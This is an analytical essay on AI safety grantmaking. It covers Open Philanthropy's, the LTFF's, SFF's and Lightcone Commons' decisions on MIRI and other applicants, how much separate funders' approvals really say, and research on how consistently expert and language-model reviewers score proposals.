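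Open Philanthropy had said in advance that it expected to renew the grant after a year and reassess MIRI in more depth after two. To renew at that point, it would probably want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning research, or some other new positive impact. The 2017 grant committed money well beyond the two-year mark, and Open Philanthropy justified it mainly with a review that had not persuaded most of its advisers about relevance.

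Open Philanthropy was probably right to update somewhat in MIRI's favour, but the size and timing of the grant seem to have depended on which reviewers it asked. It attributed the early increase largely to the two reasons above, and only the review was new evidence about MIRI. One more hostile review probably wouldn't have had as large an effect in the other direction.

Outsiders also disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy's assessment would improve. After the 2016 grant, a critic bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next review would not rate MIRI's research more favourably. The critic thought poor research explained the earlier reviews better than poor communication did. The critic conceded after the grant was renewed, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

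### Later grants by committee

Open Philanthropy then stopped relying on a single program officer to set the size of MIRI's grants. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the new process. A small group of staff and outside advisers read material from several organisations and discussed them, then each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of leaving some of it unspent. Each organisation's grant was the average of the amounts proposed for it.

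The method resembles the LTFF's averaging, except that members voted in dollars. If five members propose $4 million, $4 million, $3 million, $1 million and nothing, the organisation gets $2.4 million. A member who proposes nothing reduces the grant but can't block it, and a member who thinks the organisation harmful can't vote any lower. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. It also hoped that involving more people would make the amounts less idiosyncratic.

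The committee set the amounts of two grants to MIRI. MIRI (2019) announced the first as $2,112,500 over two years, and Open Philanthropy increased it to $2,652,500 that November. The second, in 2020, was for $7,703,750. Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI total about $14.6 million, and roughly 70% of that came through the committee.

These later grants came with almost no explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) refers readers to past writeups for the pros and cons, which Open Philanthropy saw much as it had before, and attributes the amount to the committee's combined judgement. Open Philanthropy repeated this almost word for word for the 2020 grant. It didn't publish the members' individual proposals with either grant, so the $7.7 million figure could have come from five members who all wanted that amount or from a bitterly divided committee.

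Open Philanthropy said it needed the committee because it had found it hard to understand these organisations well enough to oversee them properly, and because it believed individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the organisations. It discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its grantmaking teams.

### What the funder publishes now

The 2016 review came at the end of Open Philanthropy's most open period. Until that September, it published in-depth writeups of most grants, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*. MIRI announced its grant on 6 September. Ten days later, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) why detailed writeups would no longer be the default. He had also been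 one of the main decision-makers on the MIRI grant.

Karnofsky's main reason was that the organisation's thinking had become too complicated to explain quickly. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a promising cause, and they still gave only a broad outline. General readers couldn't see the full case, so they rarely sent useful criticism. Program officers also used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public, but now other staff wrote the public version separately.

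The MIRI review took a great deal of expert time, yet the grant page left out the details of the argument about relevance, which Open Philanthropy promised to add later. Dewey's 2017 account supplied much of what was missing, though it was one person's view. But publication did attract informed criticism. Soares replied to the reviewers point by point, and his replies make it much easier to see what the two sides disagreed about.

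Open Philanthropy's public explanations of its grants became much shorter. Grilo (2024), in *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*, looked at the largest grant in each of 30 focus areas. The grants averaged about $14 million, and 23 of the 30 write-ups had a one-paragraph main text. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, $10.7 million and explained the grant in two sentences that mentioned no doubts.

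In the discussion that followed, one commenter predicted that if Open Philanthropy published its internal analyses, readers would find errors and treat them as proof of irresponsibility. Another replied that GiveWell publishes detailed spreadsheets, gets plenty of criticism, and is more credible for it. A third pointed out that a funder can publish more than one paragraph without publishing everything. The 2016 page on MIRI was such a compromise. A staff member who had not led the investigation summarised the reasons, and MIRI checked the text before publication.

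Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has since dropped even the brief summaries. It published a page for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The database entries remain, though some now group similar grants. Staff can still write at length about a decision, but routine publication no longer includes reservations like those about MIRI.

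## When several funders judge the same project

The 2016 reviewers all answered one funder's questions about the same set of papers. A few projects have also gone to several funders, each with its own evaluators. These cases are a rough natural experiment in how different evaluators judge the same project.

Unfortunately, a lot of other things change from one funder to the next too. Suppose one funder gives the physicist $80,000 for the lie detector and a second says no. The second may only support policy work, or it may have less money and so a higher threshold. It may have read the application eight months later, when somebody else had already built a similar tool. Its lawyers may not let it pay individuals. Or it may have guessed that the first funder would pay and saved its money for something else. None of these reasons is a disagreement about how much the tool would reduce catastrophic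 risk, but in a grant database they all look like one.

Funders also rarely announce rejections, so there are few cases to compare. Most of the useful ones come from the LTFF's April 2019 report, because it often mentions what other funders had done.

### MIRI at the Long-Term Future Fund

In April 2019 the LTFF gave MIRI $50,000. Habryka wrote up the grant, and he viewed the research much more favorably than Open Philanthropy's advisers did. In the EA Funds report, he described MIRI as trying to produce basic theory on the level of Turing's, Shannon's or von Neumann's. He thought it plausible that nobody could build a very capable AI that benefits humanity without that depth of understanding of the theory of intelligent agents.

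Habryka also thought MIRI was making real progress, though he wasn't confident about how fast. His example was logical induction, which had also helped MIRI win its 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy. He was surprised that such an algorithm existed. He was unsure whether it would lead to further theory, but it made him less pessimistic about whether MIRI's methods could make progress even in principle.

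Daniel Dewey and Habryka disagreed about whether the work was relevant, which they could do even if they agreed about the quality of every proof. Dewey had found no precedent for this kind of theory helping anyone build a real AI system, whereas Habryka had in mind older cases in which basic theory helped people understand a wide range of things.

The sizes of the grants give the opposite impression. Open Philanthropy, whose advisers were mostly sceptical, announced a grant to MIRI in 2019 that was about 42 times as large as the LTFF's. Habryka kept the LTFF's grant small because MIRI's finances were already solid, and wrote that he would think very differently if he had tens of millions of dollars to give away each year.

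In the same round, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) got $150,000, three times as much as MIRI, even though Habryka had serious doubts about CFAR's future. Its founding staff had left, it seemed to be struggling to attract talented people, and its remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops that he valued most. But CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and might have had to lay off much of its staff.

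Habryka wasn't sure that $50,000 was right either. If a few organisations do most of the good, and stay good as they grow, a funder should perhaps keep giving to the ones it thinks are best well after the obvious funding gap has closed. But he doubted that he could identify them, saw value in trying many different organisations, and worried that too much money can make an organisation hire too fast or lose focus. He ended up confused about the value of giving MIRI more, and said he would think about it before the next round.

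### Borrowed endorsements

Habryka also counted other funders' support as outside-view evidence in MIRI's favour. He listed Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Jaan Tallinn, along with smaller donors he trusted.

Open Philanthropy's support had come with strong reservations. These were public and Habryka may well have known about them, but he doesn't mention them, so Open Philanthropy's name in this list looks like a strong endorsement.

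The other funders are connected as well. Tallinn co-founded FLI, and Andrew Critch, who founded BERI, had previously worked at MIRI. They may all have been right about MIRI, but the four were not independent of one another.

Approvals from several funders are stronger evidence of a project's value when the funders decide independently. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being valuable, and each funder approves 60% of valuable projects and 30% of worthless ones. One approval raises the chance to 67%, and three independent approvals raise it to 89%. But if the second and third funders just follow the first, the chance stays at 67%. Someone who sees the three grants in three databases will probably still assume something closer to 89%.

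Real funders fall somewhere in between. Habryka had his own reasons for supporting MIRI, so he was not only following Open Philanthropy, but he doesn't say what he would have done without the other funders. He did say this about Alex Turner's grant, and that kind of statement lets other funders see how much of the recommendation is new information.

A grant can also reflect less confidence in a project than it seems to. If Open Philanthropy supports a long shot because success would be enormously valuable, its approval is a sign that the project has some chance of working, not that it probably will. Another funder who treats the approval as a vote of confidence ends up more optimistic about the project than Open Philanthropy is.

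Some of the other grants in the round borrowed more openly:

- Jacob L. received $27,000 to build a private forecasting platform for researchers who study extinction risks. Habryka thought the work seemed useful but didn't assess the grant in detail, because BERI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had already investigated the project, and Jacob L. had applied only because of logistical trouble with other grantmakers.
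- Ought, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, received $50,000. The LTFF mostly repeated its reasons from the previous round, and added that Ought got nearly all its money from two sources and wanted more of them. Part of the reason for the grant was therefore to lengthen Ought's list of funders.
- Lucius Caviola received $50,000 for psychology research at Harvard, and the LTFF split the cost of the project with the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund that supported the effective altruism community. The Meta Fund was the better fit for the research on effective altruism, and the LTFF for the research on how people think about the long-term future.

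The LTFF added little new scrutiny in the first case, partly wanted to be an additional named funder in the second, and paid for a different half of the work in the third, so counting funders would overstate their agreement.

This is reasonable grantmaking, since it would have been wasteful for Habryka to repeat an investigation that two competent organisations had just finished. But it can mislead people who later count the funders as if each had investigated the project independently. Some of those people are funders themselves, who may then fund the project too.

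### Kocherga, AI Safety Camp, Lee and Yagudin

In four other cases from the same round, another body declined, hesitated, refused or hadn't yet decided.

| Application | The other body | What happened | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocherga, $50,000 | EA Meta Fund | Declined, and the LTFF funded it | Not published |
| AI Safety Camp, $25,000 | EA Grants | Left the grant to the LTFF and added its concerns | Possible harm |
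| Lauren Lee, $20,000 | CEA | Refused twice, and a private donor paid | Law, then scope |
| Mikhail Yagudin, $28,000 | CEA | Undecided when a private donor paid | Timing |

Kocherga was a Moscow café that charged visitors for their time rather than their drinks. It hosted rationality events for about 100 people a week and had largely supported itself for four years. Vyacheslav Matyuhin's team wanted to hire two more people, improve its workshops and develop a model for effective altruism groups elsewhere.

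Habryka thought the application suited the EA Meta Fund slightly better than the LTFF. The Meta Fund rejected it, and the LTFF's managers funded it because they still thought it was strong. This is the closest the 2019 cases come to a clean comparison. Both funds belonged to EA Funds, so legal restrictions probably didn't prevent the Meta Fund from making the grant, and its scope should, if anything, have made it more likely than the LTFF to fund the application.

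Budgets could still explain the difference. The LTFF had just received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, large enough that it reopened applications for two weeks. With that much extra money, it could afford grants that a poorer fund would reject even if both funds rated them the same.

The funds may also have been answering different questions. Habryka mainly hoped the grant would help talented people and ideas from Russia reach the communities working on the long-term future, most of which work in English. The Meta Fund presumably cared more about whether Kocherga would help the effective altruism movement grow. Habryka had mixed feelings about that, because he had seen other groups pay less attention to careful thinking after they began identifying with the movement. He also admitted he knew of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, though he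 thought the language barrier was a big part of the reason.

The funders disagreed less about the AI Safety Camp than the table might suggest. Nicole Ross, of CEA's EA Grants programme, had also considered funding the camp. She and Habryka agreed that the LTFF should make the grant and that the announcement should include her concerns. She worried that the camp might put off very able people, either because they had a bad experience or because they were much more talented than the other participants and came away with a low opinion of the field. She also worried about how the organisers would handle something like a sexual harassment case, a risk at any residential event.

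Habryka wrote that her concerns roughly matched his own. He had read reviews suggesting that conflicts at earlier camps had affected many participants, and he thought another conflict was the most likely way for the grant to do serious harm. Neither grantmaker objected that the camp's research was irrelevant. EA Grants' records would show no grant to this camp, and a reader could easily mistake that for a rejection.

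Writeups rarely include the doubts of someone at another funder, but Habryka needed only two short paragraphs to pass on what Ross thought. If he had done the same for Open Philanthropy in the MIRI writeup, donors would have better understood what its support meant.

Lauren Lee, a former instructor at CFAR, wanted a year to work on burnout, the skill of following through on commitments, and helping people think for themselves about AI risk. The LTFF's managers recommended a $20,000 grant. CEA turned it down because the application didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. Lee revised the application and the managers recommended the grant again in the next round, but CEA then decided it was outside the fund's historical scope.

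The first refusal was for purely legal reasons. The second was a real disagreement about what the fund was for, since the managers evidently thought that the revised project belonged in it. A project can reduce catastrophic risk without being what donors expected to pay for, and CEA published no opinion on how much Lee's would have achieved. A private donor who knew about the application then funded the project. The donor may have formed an independent view or trusted the managers, who had recommended it twice.

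Yagudin wanted to give *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads. A private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided, so CEA never refused the grant, although the report lists it with Lee's under grants that CEA did not approve.

Evaluators could easily disagree about this project's relevance. Habryka argued that the book teaches scientific thinking, that young mathematicians are unusually able and haven't settled on a career, and that many leading people in the community had come to it through the book. Those people included some of the LTFF's own managers. Committee members who owe their interest in a subject to one book will probably agree about the book's value more than outsiders would, even if none of them defers to another.

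Of these four cases, only Kocherga might have turned on relevance, and there the Meta Fund's reasons are missing.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021

The S-process removes several of these problems because its evaluators consider the same list of applications at the same time for the same funders. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took part in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million, and described it in *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*. The evaluators met four times, for hours each time, and also talked one to one, interviewed applicants and read. The software flagged applications they disagreed on so that they could discuss them.

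According to Zvi, any one of the evaluators, if given the whole $9.6 million, would have returned a substantial part of it. Suppose each would have returned a quarter. Then none of them thought that more than $7.2 million of the available grants were worth making, and if they had all liked the same projects, the round would have stopped there. It reached $9.6 million because they liked different projects, and each evaluator saw at least $2.4 million go to projects he or she would not have funded.

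The quarter is invented, and Zvi's remark is one participant's impression of what colleagues would have done. His remark also covers every kind of disagreement. An evaluator might hold money back because the project seemed irrelevant, the applicant seemed weak, or something better to fund might appear next year.

Whether that extra money was well spent depends on why only some evaluators liked those projects. They may have known things their colleagues didn't, or they may have been the ones who overestimated the projects, which is the unilateralist's curse. The meetings were a chance to find out which, so it was sensible to flag disagreements for discussion. But after evaluators discuss the applications they disagree about most, their final numbers understate their initial disagreement.

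Zvi's two main complaints were that the work took a lot of time and that it still got far less time and fewer resources than he thought such a sum deserved. He also noted that most of the money went to organisations that explicitly call themselves part of effective altruism. He wrote that people who reject that movement's way of thinking would object to the process and its results, and that some of them would find it almost as horrifying even though it was carried out with unusual virtue. When a commenter picked up on "horrifying", he replied that he had meant to acknowledge people who do feel this way, and that they should still think better of SFF for how well it executed the approach.

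The second complaint matters for any comparison between evaluators. People who learned to think about catastrophic risk from the same books, forums and friends can agree without copying each other, and can all be wrong for the same reason. A funder therefore learns less from adding a sixth or a twelfth evaluator from that group than from adding an independent one.

### What later rounds have published

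Six recommenders evaluated applications for Tallinn and FLI in the second half of 2023 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024) lists twelve recommenders, six of whom agreed to be named, in three tracks. Readers can't trace the amounts the fund published for each track in 2025 to one evaluator's ranking. For example, MIRI's small sum from the Main Track could reflect six lukewarm recommenders or one keen recommender with little money left.

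During the 2026 round, a recommender named Zach criticised SFF's process in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), shortly before the funders made their decisions. He guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same budget. He attributed part of the shortfall to real disagreements with the other recommenders or the funders, but a big part to the process.

In one of Zach's examples, a smart and experienced recommender had entered value curves that reached zero by $1.7 million for every applicant, which meant that no organisation in the round could make good use of more than that. Zach disagreed, and the recommender changed the curves for some applicants. A participant who thought the example might be about them commented that the allocations had made more sense in context, but endorsed the post.

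If Zach is right, the disagreement in the original numbers wasn't real, because the recommender had never believed in a limit of $1.7 million. But the recommender might instead have believed something close to it and then deferred to a confident colleague, which would have produced the same final curves.

Zach suspected that this sort of thing was common, especially with matching pledges, an option for applicants who want SFF to match other people's donations. Several recommenders had probably left the matching settings at their defaults. He also thought recommenders paid too little attention to what Good Ventures, the foundation behind Coefficient Giving, would do. It is often happy for other funders to skip the organisations it fully funds. A recommender who takes this into account will give such an organisation nothing, even if they think highly of it, while one who ignores it may give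 a lot. Their numbers could then differ enormously even if they agree about the organisation's work.

The round also produced nearly the data needed to study agreement. Recommenders had to spend an hour looking at the top of 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in investigating each one from 0 to 4. With six people on the Main Track and 200 applications, that would be 1,200 scores on one scale, most of them given before anybody had investigated much. The scores would be poor because an hour allows about 20 seconds per application, and Zach said the task wasn't feasible. Interest in investigating a project also differs from thinking it relevant. Still, the scores would give some idea of how often six evaluators want to investigate the same applications.

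Ethan, who runs the organisation behind SFF, replied with corrections. The round had about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025. Recommenders had to skim all of them but form opinions on only 50, and they could use the software to divide up the work. A bug that stopped people from finishing the skim affected three proposals, and his team fixed it within a day of hearing about it. He accepted that the software wasn't consistently good enough and planned to interview recommenders after the round.

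Since each recommender chose many of those 50, any two recommenders may have evaluated few of the same applications. If two people each picked 50 of 200 applications at random, they would share only about 12 or 13. Real choices would overlap more because some organisations are well known, but the shared cases would then mostly be those organisations, and everyone has already heard everyone else's opinion of them.

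In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi, who was also in that round, called Zach's specific criticisms valid but remained positive about SFF overall. He had always spent more than the expected 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. He also thought the recommenders were trying to answer too many questions at once, because they had to combine many conflicting considerations into one number, the value of another dollar. He didn't know how to avoid this without making the process even more complicated.

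Zvi also wrote that he would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more money than the 2026 round had. In 2021, he had thought any evaluator would give some of the money back. He attributes the change partly to much better funding opportunities. If one evaluator using the same process can go from having too much money to having far too little in five years, two funders who judged a project five years apart may not disagree, even if their decisions differed.

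### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's Lightcone Commons puts many of these funders and evaluators on one platform. Its first round included new applications and others imported from the LTFF and Manifund, and Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the biggest funders, and the LTFF and the ARM Fund planned to put in about $2 million each. Zvi signed up as an evaluator.

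This is in some ways the best arrangement so far for comparing judgements. Evaluators rank projects from one shared pool, and nobody has a veto, so a strong supporter's ranking can lead to a grant even if everyone else objects. However, evaluators don't have to look at every application, and Zvi plans to leave out most of those outside his main interests. If a project is missing from his list, he may have rejected it or never considered it.

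The rankings are mainly for participants. Funders can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money, but *Lightcone Commons* explains that evaluators decide who sees their evaluations. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first grants and posted a report on what the round funded.

Evaluators also earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. This pays for work that people used to do for little or nothing, and it rewards evaluators whose reasoning funders find convincing. But it could tempt evaluators to sound more certain than they are, since a funder choosing between two evaluators may prefer the one who expresses fewer doubts.

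The platform will make it even harder to tell from the number of funders behind a project how many people have judged it. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both defer to the same evaluator, a project can have two major funders but only one assessment. The same people have also worked for several of the older funds. Habryka, for example, has helped distribute more than $150 million through SFF, the LTFF, the ARM Fund and Lightspeed Grants.

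Lightcone agreed to waive its fees on the LTFF's contribution to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* welcomed this but thought the bigger issue was bias in where the money goes. The commenter expected many recipients in a field this small to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

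## How much agreement expert evaluators reach when it is measured

AI safety funders do not seem to have published any figure for how consistently their evaluators score applications. Researchers have measured this elsewhere, mostly at medical research agencies and one large machine learning conference. Their results give a rough idea of what to expect from a fund like the LTFF.

### The intraclass correlation

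Scores vary for two reasons: some applications are better than others, and evaluators disagree about the same application. The intraclass correlation, the usual statistic for inter-rater reliability, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between applications. If *B* is the variance between applications and *W* is the variance among evaluators scoring the same application, then

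*r* = *B* / (*B* + *W*).

When *r* is 1, evaluators always give an application the same score. When it is 0, one evaluator's score doesn't help predict another's.

In this invented example, two managers score four applications on the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5.

| Application | First manager | Second manager | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Research stipend | 2 | 4 | 3 |
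| Podcast | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Essay contest | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The managers are always two points apart, so *W* is 2. The four averages have a variance of 7.58, but disagreement contributes 1 of that because each average is based on only two noisy scores. This leaves 6.58 for *B*, so *r* is 6.58/8.58, or 0.77.

Now suppose the fund has a threshold of 2.9 and publishes scores only for the tool and the stipend, which it approved. The managers are still two points apart, but the averages of 4 and 3 have a variance of only 0.5, less than disagreement alone would produce, so the estimates of *B* and *r* are both zero. Leaving out the rejected applications makes managers who seemed to agree well seem not to agree at all.

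A high *r* doesn't mean the scores are correct. Two managers with the same mistaken view of which research matters could give scores with an *r* of 1.

Averaging several scores makes the result more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* independent evaluators:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If *r* is 0.2 and four evaluators score each application, this is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. If four other evaluators of the same kind scored the same applications, their averages would correlate at about 0.5 with the first group's.

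The next table shows what this means for decisions at a fund that approves 30% of applications, as the LTFF did in the year to March 2023. It assumes that *r* is 0.2 and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Evaluators per application | Reliability of the average | Approved grants a second group would reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 48% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 33% |

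If both groups picked grants at random, the second would reject 70% of the first group's choices.

### Reviewers of medical research

Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers give 83 ratings to 25 real applications. Their estimate of *r* was zero, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit was 0.14. The reviewers also disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

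Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that the NIH had funded all 25 applications, so they were in roughly the top 18%. This is the same problem as with the invented tool and stipend. They calculated *r* for 2,076 NIH applications, including the bad ones, and got 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for an average of three. For 72 applications to another biomedical programme, they got 0.37 and 0.64. When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds of either set, the estimate fell to zero.

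NIH reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, so Pier's result doesn't show that NIH review is arbitrary. But a funder also has to choose among the good applications, and reviewers seem to be of little help with that. This hardly matters if the good applications are about equally valuable, but it matters a lot if a few are worth far more than the rest, as people who want to give champions more power tend to believe.

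Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewing each one. The NIH had rejected half of the proposals at first and funded them after revision. The average overall score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reliability would probably be higher across the full range of applications, because all 48 of these projects were good enough to win funding eventually.

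On separate criteria, the reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three of them reached a reliability of about 0.3. They agreed much less about significance, or how much the project would matter, where reaching 0.5 would have taken 17 to 21 reviewers. Significance is the closest criterion in medical review to catastrophic-risk relevance. If AI safety evaluators are similar, they will agree more readily about whether the physicist with the lie detector is capable than about whether the lie detector would make a catastrophe less likely.

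Forscher and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have judged investigators by counting their publications and past grants. That would produce agreement whether or not those counts predict good research.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found somewhat better agreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the reliability of the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the average score to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

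Specialists were expected to agree more than general panel members, but they disagreed about 15% more. They may notice more things to disagree about, and they may also have received the hardest applications. Correcting every score for how generous its reviewer usually was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications.

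Some studies have found much more agreement. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, lists several figures of about 0.2 for single reviewers, but also one of 0.80 from a study that modelled some of the complexities of multi-stage review. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts, usually three, who assessed each proposal to an EU research programme. They mostly agreed even before they met to discuss their scores. The study suggests this may be partly because the proposals were so good.

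Reviewers' scores can be close together and still have low reliability. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers were on average only about half a point from an application's mean score, on a scale from 1 to 7. Dam had the smallest disagreement of the four funders but also the lowest reliability, at 0.18, because its reviewers gave most applications similar scores. A fund could therefore truthfully report that its managers rarely differ by more than a point, even if their scores barely distinguish one project from another.

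Reviewers can also disagree with their own earlier scores. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of mock proposals. When a proposal had no weaknesses, 55% of reviewers chose the same overall score. When both the method and the investigator looked risky, only 29% did. Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored their summaries again. For three of the four kinds of proposal, the intraclass correlation between their old and new overall scores was between 0.53 and 0.62. For the proposal with only a risky method it was zero, though only 26 people rescored it. Two fund managers may therefore disagree partly because each manager's own scores vary from day to day.

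### Two committees for the same papers

Funders have to decide whether to fund an application as well as score it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how often two committees make the same decision about a paper.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, sent about 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

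Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committee members didn't know that others were judging the same papers. They disagreed about 23% of them, compared with 35% expected by chance. Again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed.

The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.59. With that correlation and an acceptance rate of 23%, the bell-curve calculation predicts that one committee would reject 49% of the papers the other accepted. The actual figure was 51%, so the calculation works well here.

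Many of these disagreements were about borderline papers. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if papers that one committee narrowly rejected and the other narrowly accepted count as agreements. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions and each was unanimous, so anyone who saw only one committee would have thought the case was clear.

Stricter selection made the outcome more arbitrary. If the conference had rejected the accepted papers its committees considered marginal, one committee would have turned down 63% of the other's choices. For the 3% of papers that the committees chose for special presentation, the figure was 89%. If the same is true of grant applications, then as the LTFF raised its funding threshold, its approvals probably depended more on which managers did the scoring.

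The committees could also flag papers for ethical concerns. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. That is more overlap than expected by chance, but it suggests that people often don't notice the same possible harms. A fund that relies on one worried manager to stop a dangerous project may approve it because a different manager read the application.

### Specialists rating AI safety research

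These experiments were about medicine and machine learning in general. The closest thing for AI safety is a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research from 1 to 5, and 53 did. Of the 105 areas listed, 76 got enough ratings to analyse.

Survey respondents rated importance and tractability separately, whereas a fund's overall score combines them. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that spending $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. Importance is close to catastrophic-risk relevance, except that the threshold for "severe harm" was 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage,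 far short of a global catastrophe.

| Research area | Average importance | Variance | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 0.29 | 7 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 | 0.38 | 16 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 2.55 | 8 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 2.63 | 12 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 2.95 | 7 |

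Specialists disagreed about the importance of feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal parts compute its answers. Their ratings varied more than numbers picked at random from 1 to 5, which would have a variance of about 2. Some must have thought the field very important and others hardly important. They agreed much more about monitoring AI agents. Two managers could therefore agree almost perfectly on one application and be far apart on the next, depending on the field.

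Embedded agency and decision theory, the areas closest to MIRI's old agenda, had average importance ratings of 3.55 and 3.70. Neither was among the ten most disputed areas.

The survey is weak evidence about any single area. With seven raters, one or two people can change the variance a lot. The table shows extremes from a long list, and these partly reflect luck. The raters mostly chose to rate areas they knew, and people tend to think their own field is important. O'Brien and colleagues give variances for only 15 areas, so readers can't calculate an intraclass correlation from the report. An evaluator who thinks interpretability is vital can still think that a particular interpretability project is useless.

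Disagreement is probably larger outside the safety community. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The groups disagreed about how important AI safety is. Most managers of AI safety funds presumably belong to the second group, so they may agree with each other on questions that still divide the wider field.

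### Ratings by language models

Language models could in principle provide many more ratings at little cost. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared the preferences of several models with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples of research plans. The best model, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time. Its kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 73.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.27, so more of its agreement could have been chance. Today's models are much stronger and might do better.

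*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) explains that low agreement among human reviewers limits how well any model can match one reviewer's scores. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, even a model that perfectly predicted the average score of all possible reviewers would have a correlation of only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with that reviewer's scores. A low correlation could therefore mean that the model is bad or that the reviewer's scores are noisy.

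*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares four models with a panel of people on 70 research proposals. It uses the agreement between individual reviewers and the panel as the benchmark, which is sensible because a model then only has to match the panel as well as a person does.

None of these comparisons used applications to AI safety funds. A 2026 forum post, *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, compares AI safety projects using the same forecasting question for each: whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside body will take a costly, publicly documented action that relies on the project's work. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, this could be an AI company documenting its use of those tools in an official evaluation.

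Anyone can check such a forecast later, unlike a score for relevance. But the forecast is about whether others will use the work, and people can use work that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The post acknowledges that the question doesn't suit projects such as community spaces.

### What carries over to AI safety funds

A reasonable guess is that one AI safety evaluator's overall score has a reliability of 0.2 to 0.35, measured across all of a fund's applications. Reliabilities for medical reviewers and the Norwegian funders mostly fall in or near this range, and AI safety managers have less feedback to learn from than either group. With two or three managers per application, as the LTFF had in 2023, the average of their scores would have a reliability of 0.33 to 0.62. Judgements of relevance alone would probably be less reliable.

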